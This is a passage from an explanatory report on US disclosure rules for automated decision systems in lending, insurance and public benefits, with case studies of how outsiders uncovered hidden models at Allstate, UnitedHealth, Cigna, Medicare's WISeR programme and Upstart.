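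Neither law makes the lender reveal whether people wrote its criteria or an algorithm fitted them to data. Suppose the lender uses the fitted scorecard, which refused the invented applicant. She lost 29 points for her missed payment compared with a clean record, 15 for her income compared with the top band, and fewer on everything else. The lender could accurately give "delinquent credit obligations" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as its reasons. But on the committee's hand-set card she lost 20 and 15 points for the same two characteristics, so she would have received an identical letter under that card if the committee had set the pass mark at 80.

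A credit score in the notice shows that a model played some part in the decision, because the FCRA defines such a score as the product of "a statistical tool or modeling system". But the lender usually bought that score, and the notice may not mention a second model that the lender built itself.

Refusal letters are more informative when many are compared. If a lender publishes three criteria and 200 refusal letters cite eleven different reasons, either the published list is incomplete or the letters are inaccurate. Lenders must also disclose any single factor that triggered an automatic refusal. If a letter cites a recent bankruptcy as that factor, one approved applicant with an equally recent bankruptcy would cast doubt on that explanation.

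### The federal circulars on complex algorithms

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, issued a circular on lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence.

Under a second circular, issued in September 2023, a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the checklist in the regulator's sample forms if the real reason is something else. For example, "purchasing history" is too vague if the lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shops.

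Circulars are guidance, and courts don't have to follow them. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has retreated from many of its earlier positions, so applicants can't count on it to enforce the reasoning in these two. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the ECOA and Regulation B, not from the circulars, and applicants can sue a lender that breaches it. State attorneys general can also act, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with the student lender Earnest.

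### Colorado's new Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), it would have required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. Industry objected, the governor had reservations, and the state postponed the law to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department intervened. A month later the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which focuses on disclosure.

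The new Act covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. A rule written into a program can meet this definition as easily as a neural network can. Whether a system uses machine learning matters only for spreadsheets, which are exempt if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning or language models. The Act also exempts calculators, databases, and tools that staff use only to summarise or organise information for human review.

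An operator has duties only if the ADMT "materially influences" an important decision about lending, insurance, housing, work, education, health care or public benefits, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a negligible factor in it. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two interpretations of "negligible". Under the stricter one, only a trifling or incidental factor is negligible, while under the looser one, a factor can be negligible if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. The state chose the looser one in its revised draft of October 6, according to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

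The draft rules presume material influence if the output concerns the applicant, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information, and the decision agrees with the output. The operator can rebut this presumption with evidence, for example that a qualified employee independently reviewed substantial other information. Crenshaw reports that the October draft also accepts a consistently applied hard cut-off.

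That exception gives operators a reason to attribute decisions to a rule. Suppose a lender refuses somebody who earns $29,000 and also has a poor score from a learned model. If the lender has a documented minimum income of $30,000, it can argue that it refused the applicant because of the minimum and that the model played no part. That may be true, but if the lender approved other people who earn $29,000, it didn't apply the minimum consistently, and pooled records from applicants could show this.

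### What Coloradans will receive

An operator must give notice before using a covered ADMT. A prominent public posting is enough, and researchers and journalists can read it too. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the operator must send the affected person a plain description of the decision and the ADMT's role in it. The person must be able to find out the system's name, version number and developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used. They can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human review the decision.

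The description of the ADMT's role may not show what kind of system it is. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes sample letters. In one, an organisation denies an applicant a homebuyer's grant because their income is above a fixed limit of $75,000. The letter says that the organisation used "an automated system" and that an employee reviewed the decision. This wording would also be accurate if a neural network had made the assessment.

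The system's name and developer will often be more useful, because applicants can use them to find the supplier's marketing. Groundwork and its partners found their evidence of AI pricing at Instacart this way. Version numbers can also show that somebody updated the system, for example if people refused in March report a different version from people refused in April. Developers must also tell operators what categories of data they used to train a system. That description would be strong evidence of a learned model, but the Act doesn't give applicants a right to see it.

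The August draft goes further than the Act in some respects. Under the draft, if a score was a principal reason for a decision, the operator must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. An operator that can't explain how its system influenced a decision breaks the rules. According to Crenshaw, the October draft also treats final scores as personal data that people can request. If enough volunteers shared their scores and details, an auditor could fit a surrogate model.

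Lenders can combine the state disclosure with their federal notice. Under the August draft, the lender could keep the two stock reasons in the hypothetical applicant's letter, but it would have to add a link to the system's name, version, developer and data sources. The lender could withhold trade secrets if it told her it was doing so.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, an operator will normally get 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general's office plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw. The attorney general must adopt rules before January 1, according to his office's page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and the final rules may differ from the drafts. On October 8, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules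 Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit. Because xAI challenged the 2024 law, it is unclear whether the suspension will continue under the new one.

### California's narrower definition

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules with Colorado's. California's rules are part of its consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's Act has no size limit.

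California defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

A covered business must give notice before or when it collects the information. The notice must list the kinds of information that affect the output and explain how the business uses the output, what part humans play, and how it decides about people who opt out. After a decision, a person can request the output and an account of how the system produced it, including the parameters. An unrounded parameter, such as a weight of 0.8371, would suggest a learned model. Businesses must also generally offer either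 an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

These rights cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits. The privacy law also exempts personal information governed by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of what a bank learns from a consumer's loan application. The rules may therefore add little for many borrowers.

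### Four systems under both definitions

The table assumes that the operator and the decision are otherwise within the scope of each law.

| System | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule that a program applies automatically | Probably covered, though businesses want an exemption | Covered |
| Scorecard that a program applies automatically | Covered | Covered |
| Spreadsheet that an employee must analyse | Exempt, unless it uses machine learning or a language model | Exempt, if it doesn't replace human decision-making |
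| Model whose output a clerk approves | Presumed covered if the clerk sees the output and agrees with it | Covered unless the clerk's review meets all three conditions |

If a program applies a scorecard automatically, neither definition depends on whether a committee or an algorithm set the points. The difference could matter in Colorado if an employee works from a spreadsheet. The drafts don't resolve whether that spreadsheet "uses" machine learning when an algorithm produced the points, and a lender could argue that it doesn't, because a fitted scorecard may contain only a table of points and a sum.

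The clerk example shows how far the two laws differ. Suppose she spends 30 seconds on each case and has never rejected a recommendation. If she looks only at the score, California treats the model as ADMT. If she also studies the file, understands the score and can overrule it, the model falls outside the rules, and the lender need not mention it, however much the score influences her.

Colorado has no general exemption for decisions that people review. ZwillGen, a law firm, suggests that an operator might still argue that its system had no material influence if a reviewer examined every output and the underlying information and used independent judgment. That argument would depend on how reviewers actually work. An applicant can't observe this, but she could ask the attorney general to check it against the records that the lender must keep for at least three years.

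### Objections from business and consumer groups

Business groups consider Colorado's threshold too low and too vague. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, contrasts it with California's threshold, which software meets only if it substantially replaces human decisions. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wants Colorado to confirm that software doesn't materially influence a decision when it only picks out cases for human review.

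Crenshaw objects to presuming that a model influenced every decision that matches its output, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. If a loan officer who never looked at the model would still agree with it in 95 cases out of 100, agreement is weak evidence that the model influenced her. But applicants can see only the agreement, while the lender has the records that could show how she decided, so it seems reasonable to make the lender produce them.

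The Chamber also wants the state to exempt "if-then" cut-off rules, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. This exemption would give operators the same incentive as under the EU's AI Act to describe their systems as rule-based. A decision tree fitted to data is also a set of if-then cut-offs. The proposed exemption is for criteria that people set in advance, but an applicant who received no notice would have to trust the operator's account of where the criteria came from.

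Crenshaw complains that the state has published no cost figures, and he wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. He also objects to naming every source of data, including those a supplier used, and to handing over final scores, because people could use the scores to reverse-engineer a model. That concern is realistic, since auditors want the scores for much the same reason. Whether the risk outweighs the benefit depends on how much detail the scores give. A single score reveals little, and even a good surrogate model wouldn't give a competitor the training data.

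Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In July the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and two other groups asked the state to close loopholes in the Act. In October EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would still let operators avoid responsibility.

The Act's exemptions are broad. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms. It exempts most decisions by organisations covered by federal health privacy law, including health insurers. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so an operator might argue that it need not give notice of a model that flags suspicious claims.

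Operators also decide, at least initially, whether their software is covered. If a person receives no notice, the operator may not use ADMT, may have judged its software's influence negligible, or may be breaking the law. The lack of a notice is therefore very weak evidence that no learned model was involved.

### Insurance

State regulators supervise most US insurance. Their national association adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing AI systems, including procedures for telling consumers when they use one. The bulletin also describes the documents that a regulator may request about models, data and suppliers. Regulators therefore have a good chance of discovering a learned model, but policyholders gain no new right to see the documents. The FCRA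 adds a narrower duty to notify customers when an insurer refuses cover or charges more because of a consumer report.

Health insurers increasingly use AI to review claims and requests for prior authorisation, or approval before treatment. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) surveys the federal and state protections for patients. Since January 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and insurers on the federal marketplace to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation for anything except drugs. A reason such as "Not medically necessary for more than 14 days" might satisfy this rule without revealing that a model predicted the 14 days. This kind of prediction is at issue in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's Medicare plans.

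California has gone further since 2025. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and a health plan must disclose in its written review policies any use of AI, algorithms or other software. The disclosure duty also covers rule-based programs.

People with health coverage through an employer can also request, after a denial, free copies of the documents relevant to their claim and of any internal rule or guideline the plan relied on. A patient could ask for software outputs and the name of any tool used to review her case. If the plan sends a written guideline that doesn't explain the denial, she has good reason to ask what else it used.

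### Public agencies

US federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses, and the 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700. An entry can reveal a learned model directly, because it describes the system's purpose and outputs. But federal guidance excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so an agency that misclassifies a learned model as rule-based will leave it out. The inventories also don't cover state-run systems, including many that decide on benefits.

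In December 2024, New York passed a law on automated decisions by state bodies. The original version covered public benefits and required human oversight. Amendments in early 2025 largely limited the public disclosures to software for employment decisions and required the state's technology office to keep an inventory of AI systems. Benefits claimants who want to know how the state assessed them will therefore often have to request the contract, the specifications and any validation study under public records law. A validation study that compares predictions with past outcomes would strongly suggest that the system uses a learned model.

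### Attempts to override state law

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the administration's efforts as one sign of the concern about overregulation that led Colorado to rewrite its law. Although an executive order can't repeal a state law, Congress can override one, and KFF noted in May that Congress was considering AI legislation. When Zweifel-Keegan wrote on November 20, both states' rules were still due to begin on January 1.

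Colorado's definition covers ordinary programs as well as AI, so if Congress overrode only state rules on "artificial intelligence", Colorado might still be able to require notices about programs that follow written rules but not about learned models. Operators would then have a reason to describe their systems as AI.

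## How were hidden models found in insurance?

US insurers rarely have to tell customers that a learned model set their price or ended their treatment. In the best-documented cases, outsiders found the evidence through price filings with state regulators, internal documents that reached journalists, lawsuits and a public-records request. Two of the systems that people called AI worked more like written lists and thresholds.

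### Allstate's 1,101-page table

In 2013 the car insurer Allstate asked Maryland's insurance regulator to approve new prices for about 93,000 customers. Its new model of accident risk implied that nearly all of them were paying the wrong amount. A 36-year-old man in Prince George's County paid more than $7,500 every six months, and Allstate calculated that he should pay about $3,750.

Allstate proposed an extra multiplier, Complementary Group Rating (CGR), that would at first move each customer only part of the way to the new price. Customers would have seen only the premium on their renewal notice. The 36-year-old's premium would have gone down by $26, and Allstate would not have had to tell him that, under its own risk model, the right discount was more than $3,700. The Markup, a news organisation that investigated the plan with Consumer Reports, published these figures in 2020.

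The multiplier came partly from "retention models". Allstate told Louisiana's regulator that these models estimate how likely a customer is to stay if her price changes. They had dozens of inputs, including the number of women on the policy, the age of the youngest driver and the number of vehicles. Allstate used their predictions to give each customer a multiplier between 0.1066 and 9.3823, and published the multipliers in a table of 1,101 pages. The table listed them by the oldest driver's gender and birth date, the location, and the years spent with a previous insurer.

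One Allstate customer paid $6,149.75. The new risk model put his price at $1,795.52, but Allstate proposed to lower it by only $5.83. If the multiplier applied directly to the new price, his multiplier would have been about 3.42, which would have cancelled almost all of the reduction under the new model.

This is a much larger version of the lookup table from the first section, and Allstate could truthfully have said that it charged everyone according to a filed table. In Georgia, it made the related argument that the regulator should approve its algorithm because the state had already approved every variable in it, but Georgia rejected the plan. Florida's regulator objected to where the numbers came from, writing that a premium based on a driver's "modeled reaction to rate changes" was "unfairly discriminatory".

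### What a three-level tree could reproduce

Reporters went through hundreds of Allstate filings and found only one, from Maryland, with prices for individual customers. After Maryland's officials asked for more information, Allstate added a file in 2014 covering 92,792 policies. The file listed each policy's current price, its price under the new risk model and the price Allstate proposed to charge.

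The Markup first fitted a linear regression that predicted the proposed price from the other two prices. The regression had an R-squared of 0.994, but a plot of its errors showed a cluster of customers who didn't fit, all with proposed increases above 9.5%. After the reporters removed 70 policies that they could not match to census data, the rest fell into three groups.

| Group | Policies | Share | Proposed change |
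|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 48,700 | 52.5% | At most 0.5% off |
| Small increase | 42,191 | 45.5% | Up to about 5% |
| Large increase | 1,831 | 2.0% | 9.5% to 20% |

They then trained a decision tree on 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. The tree was limited to three yes-or-no tests in a row. Its inputs were the prices, the customer's age, gender, and years with a previous insurer, and the income and racial make-up of the area. The pattern it found used only amounts of money. The tree first separated out customers whose price the new model would lower. Among the rest, those who already paid at least $1,883.97 and were due an increase of at least $381 got the large increase.

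The tree put 99.69% of the test policies in the right group. But large increases were so rare that a tree that used only the first question, and predicted a small increase for everyone else, would have been right about 98% of the time. The results for large increases are more informative. The tree found 356 of the 366 in the test data, with seven false alarms.

The tree is a surrogate model that makes the effect of a huge table easy for an auditor to state. Allstate would have charged its biggest spenders more, and the reporters called the result a "suckers list". The tree does not show how Allstate calculated the prices. A customer's current premium was not among the details that identified her multiplier, so $1,883.97 may not appear in Allstate's own criteria. An outsider with only the prices and the tree might have concluded that Allstate used a three-line written rule.

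The exceptions count against that conclusion, because a written rule with exactly these cut-offs would have produced none. In the full data, 200 customers met both conditions for a large increase but would have paid only about 5% more. Of these, 128 paid between $1,883 and $1,983, close to the cut-off. The other 72 paid more than that and were due increases of $381 to $609.

One of The Markup's examples appears to be an exception to the tree's criteria. Two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County were each due an increase of about $1,166. The one who paid $3,610.58 would have paid $706 more, and the one who paid $1,885.32 would have paid only $86 more. But the second woman's premium was $1.35 above the cut-off, so the tree would have given her a large increase too.

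Exceptions like these show that the tree only approximates the real system, but they don't prove that the real system was learned. A tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold, so it also makes mistakes near the boundary of a written rule that uses percentages. An increase of $381 is about 20% of $1,884, and a percentage rule might explain some of the 72. It would not explain the second woman's case, because she was due an increase of 62%. The proof of a learned model came from the filing, in which Allstate named its retention models and listed their inputs, while the statistics showed how those models would have affected customers.

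The large increases would have fallen disproportionately on men, on people aged 41 to 62, and on areas where more than 75% of residents were not white. About 71% of customers aged 63 and over were due a discount, typically of about $164, but the typical discount on offer was $1.64.

### What Allstate disputes

The reporters sent Allstate their code, but the company declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the analysis. A spokesperson said that Allstate's plans comply with state law and that the Maryland proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption". She later called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because Allstate never used the plan.

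The plan never took effect in Maryland, so no customer there paid these prices. The reporters found retention models in Allstate's plans in ten other states, but without individual prices they couldn't tell whether those models worked the same way. One of Allstate's lawyers had earlier defended CGR by saying it brought "uniform, mathematical rigor" to what had been an ad hoc practice. That is a reasonable point about consistency, but it doesn't address the regulators' objection that customers with the same risk would pay different prices.

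Allstate and Maryland also disagree about how the plan ended. A Maryland official wrote to the company in May 2014 that "the filing is disapproved", but the public database lists it as "withdrawn". The state says Allstate withdrew the filing only after receiving the letter. The letter was missing from the public file, and officials at first told reporters that it did not exist. In February 2015, Allstate told Louisiana's regulator that no state had disapproved the plan.

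Regulatory filings are good evidence because insurers write them under a legal duty, but they are incomplete, so a filing that mentions no model is weak evidence that there isn't one. Insurers can mark attachments as trade secrets. Louisiana's chief actuary said of insurers' models, "we don't even know half the models' names". New Mexico regulators had approved Allstate's filing without reviewing it and didn't know whether it contained a retention model. Allstate listed Nevada and West Virginia among the states where it used one, but officials in both states said they knew of none.

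### The California and Texas cases

Customers sued Allstate in California in 2015, and a federal court referred the dispute to the state's insurance commissioner. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* describes expert testimony from that proceeding. After reading internal Allstate documents and employees' depositions, an actuary for the state said the company gave unduly small discounts to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, a group unlikely to shop around. An expert for the campaign group Consumer Watchdog estimated the total overcharge at about $1 billion over a decade.

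Allstate denies ever considering willingness to pay in California, and points out that the state approved the plan in 2011. The parties agreed to try mediation in early 2022.

California permits only a limited set of rating factors. Consumer Watchdog's founder alleges that Allstate's actuaries chose numbers for those factors that penalised loyal customers, not that they hid a model inside a table. If he is right, a hand-set table had much the same effect as Maryland's retention models would have had, and an auditor who looked only for machine learning would have missed the penalty.

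In Texas, customers brought a class action soon after the Maryland investigation and cited it in their complaint. They alleged that Allstate charged long-standing policyholders more than otherwise identical new ones. The case was still open in early 2022.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Its members often need weeks in a nursing home after a fall or a stroke, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. In July his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for his nursing home, saying that he didn't need more days there and could safely leave. He and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

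The decision looked to Lokken like a medical judgement about his own case. According to the lawsuit his estate brought in November 2023, a program called nH Predict, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, was behind it. Richard Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, written that month, summarises the complaint. The program uses a database of six million patients to predict how much care a new patient should need, based on the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealthcare used the prediction to set the date it would stop paying.

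The health news organisation STAT had exposed the program's role earlier in 2023. It described an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer was a smaller company that also used naviHealth. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on the seventeenth, although her notes recorded severe pain and she couldn't dress herself. One such match could be a coincidence. An analyst with predictions and payment end dates for several hundred patients could check whether payment usually stopped on the predicted day, but only the insurer has the predictions.

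In November 2023, STAT reported on internal documents that showed more directly how staff used the program. Managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length it predicted, tightening an earlier target of 3%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if the target applied to an employee's average rather than to every patient, it left little room for independent judgement.

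UnitedHealth says that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations". It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and says that the decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The dispute is about a mixed system, since nobody denies that the model existed or that people issued the decisions. The important questions are how often those people departed from the prediction and what happened to them when they did.

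### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, a figure that news reports and social media posts often repeat. They derive it from appeals, saying that patients who appealed a denial won more than 90% of the time. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

Suppose the insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them, and 180 appeals succeed, showing that those denials were wrong. The overall error rate could then be anywhere between 0.18%, if the 99,800 denials nobody has reviewed were all right, and 99.98%, if they were all wrong. The appeals can't narrow this range much, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

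The result of an appeal also doesn't show whether the model was right. An appeal may succeed because the patient's doctor sent new evidence, or because a member of staff ended the payments earlier than the model suggested, and it may fail even if the model was wrong. Lokken lost several appeals. Dale Tetzloff, the second patient named in the complaint, won his first appeal after a stroke, but the insurer ended his payments again some weeks later.

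Still, a reversal rate of 90% would be a bad sign if the plaintiffs can prove it. It would mean that the insurer's first decisions were rarely upheld when patients asked for a review. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, mentions a separate allegation that more than 80% of prior authorisation denials were reversed on appeal.

### What the lawsuit has brought out

UnitedHealth asked the federal court in Minnesota to dismiss the case. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. The insurer had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, without mentioning AI. The court could examine whether the company had made decisions the way it described without deciding who deserved care.

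That reasoning could help in other cases of undisclosed models. A claimant may not need a law requiring AI disclosure if the operator has promised in writing that somebody else makes the decision.

The surviving claims allowed the case to proceed to discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. According to Zachary, a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to turn over documents about nH Predict. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, confirms that the lawsuit has forced the company to hand over internal information.

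Discovery can uncover material that no outside test could produce, such as predictions, staff targets and emails about them. But the documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and courts often let companies keep sensitive ones confidential. The public may learn what they contain only if the lawyers quote them in a later filing or at trial. The case has also taken three years so far, and Lokken died before it began.

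### Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's therapy reviews

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system at the health insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna sent patients letters refusing payment for a test or treatment as not medically necessary. One patient, a doctor, got a bill of about $350 for a vitamin D test.

Cigna's PxDx system compared two codes on each claim, one for the procedure and one for the diagnosis. If the diagnosis was not one Cigna accepted for that procedure, the system flagged the claim. A company doctor could then reject flagged claims in batches without opening the files. According to internal records, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

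Cigna's PxDx looks up a pair of codes on a list, so it is a rule-based system, provided that people wrote the list. Many people called it AI, and Payerchin's magazine, *Medical Economics*, was among the outlets that wrote of Cigna using AI to reject claims. Cigna describes PxDx as simple technology that sorts claims by their codes. The company says that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors and denies nobody care, because the review happens after treatment.

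An analyst with enough past claims could have checked, without the internal records, whether the system used only the two codes. If it did, every claim with the same pair of codes would get the same result, whatever the patient's age or history. A learned model with more inputs would give different results for some of those claims. The check could not show who or what had drawn up the list.

ProPublica reported in November 2024 that UnitedHealth had a program that flagged patients who were having a lot of psychotherapy and therapists who provided a lot of it. UnitedHealth called the flags algorithms. They included simple thresholds, such as a maximum number of sessions in a given number of months. Staff then questioned the therapist and could cut off payment. In New York alone, according to ProPublica, this led the company to refuse payment for more than 34,000 sessions between 2013 and 2020.

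Patients and therapists saw a review of whether treatment was still necessary, but would not have known that the number of sessions had triggered it. Lawsuits and regulatory investigations revealed the thresholds. By the end of 2021, authorities in three states had found UnitedHealth's program unlawful. ProPublica reported that the company continued using similar thresholds elsewhere. UnitedHealth maintains that its reviews comply with the law.

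The serious complaint about both systems is that the insurer presented an automatic flag as an individual medical judgement. That complaint applies however the criteria were set, and either system could have caused the harm its critics describe without machine learning. Calling PxDx AI may even have helped Cigna, because the company could dispute the label without explaining why its doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case.

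### Medicare's WISeR programme

The government announced from the start that WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) would involve AI, but revealed little about what the AI did. Since January 1, 2026, patients with traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors who don't ask in advance face a review before Medicare pays them.

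The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, hired one technology company for each state. In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS invited the companies to use AI and machine learning. According to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*, they must also employ clinicians to validate the results.

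Patients might not realise that AI is involved. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a patient named Magnuson, whose doctors requested approval for a spinal injection three times and sent more documentation after the first refusal. All three requests failed, and he learned that AI was involved only at the third. He concluded that no person had made the decision. He may have been wrong, because CMS's rules require a clinician to review every refusal, but he had no way to check.

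The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked CMS for its contracts with the companies, any tests of the software for accuracy or bias, and any audits. EFF sued for these records in March 2026. CMS had been using the system since the start of the year, according to EFF's *Complaint* (2026). CMS has since released the records in stages. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 others on October 27.

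### What the WISeR records show

Much of the material concerns delays. The companies were supposed to answer requests within three days, but EFF found one that had waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* covers letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. In Arizona, the contractor had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, that it had noticed "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following its guidance.

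The New Jersey and Arizona contractors blamed a rushed start. The Arizona contractor said its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical reviews. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Doctors' comments in the released records describe patients in pain while they waited, but the comments came from a feedback form, so they can't show how common such cases were.

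The Ohio records reveal the most about the technology. About a month before the launch, the contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would automatically approve every request until the full version was ready. If it did, the "AI" in Ohio was at first a single fixed rule, and an auditor who tested it then would have learned nothing about the later system. Some features were still unfinished in April.

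Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. That might reflect the software, the reviewers, Medicare's criteria or the way CMS pays the companies. Each company receives a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, but loses that payment if the patient wins on appeal. Traditional contractors instead receive the cost of their reviews, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026). CMS reduces the pay of companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to EFF. If a company's share of the savings from one refused procedure were $200, it would still receive at least $180 with a poor score.

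CMS's main answer to its critics is that licensed clinicians determine all recommendations not to pay. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports this answer alongside EFF's concern that reviewers may lack the time or authority to overrule the software. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* presents the denial rates as an allegation that CMS contests by pointing to its clinicians. Cigna also had doctors sign its refusals. Records of how long each WISeR review took, and how often the clinician disagreed with the software, would help settle the dispute.

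The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies. Yet when Think Global Health asked all six companies for information for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, only Oklahoma's contractor answered in any depth. Both that contractor and the one for Texas referred questions about overall refusal rates to CMS.

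The roughly 1,800 pages released reveal a good deal about WISeR's contracts, payments and delays, but EFF says that little is still known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on. The October release includes applications from 66 companies, among them the six that CMS chose. The applications are a natural place to look for the type of model and the role of human reviewers, but they describe what each company offered to build, which can be far from what it runs on the first day, as Innovaccer's case shows.

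EFF expects more records, but the WISeR programme may end before they can help patients. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on federal spending for WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on December 11, 2026.

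## How were hidden models found in credit?

Insurers could present a model's output as a filed price or a doctor's judgement. Lenders can hide less, because most people who apply for credit expect the lender to score them. But applicants seldom know which facts the lender uses, how it combines them, or whether the reasons in a refusal letter describe what the system did. In four well-documented cases, investigators tried to find out, using invented applicants, donated credit files, a bank's own records and a state's legal powers.

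### Upstart and the price of a college

Upstart, a US online lending platform, says it uses machine learning and considers applicants' education, but keeps its formula secret. The Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, wanted to know how much the choice of college could cost a borrower. It filled in dozens of online applications, changing only the college, according to the US radio station WSHU (2020).

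The invented applicant in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) was 24, lived in New York City, had a bachelor's degree and had worked as an analyst for five months. He earned $50,000 a year, had $5,000 in savings and wanted a five-year, $30,000 loan to refinance his student loans.

| College | Annual rate, including fees | Origination fee | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
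| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

Howard is a historically Black university, and New Mexico State is officially a Hispanic-serving one. The Howard graduate would have repaid about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate. On a three-year loan, the difference was only $583.

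The group published one quote per college and loan term, so readers can't tell how much the price varied between identical applications. But a gap of five percentage points is large, and the group says the pattern held for other colleges it tried. The test is good evidence that the college affected the price, but it doesn't show how.

The same report covers Wells Fargo, which quoted an average rate of 10.87% for a student at a Los Angeles community college and 8.22% for one at a nearby four-year university. Part of the explanation was public. The bank sold community college students a separate loan with its own range of rates, so a written rule sorted the two students before any score affected their rates.

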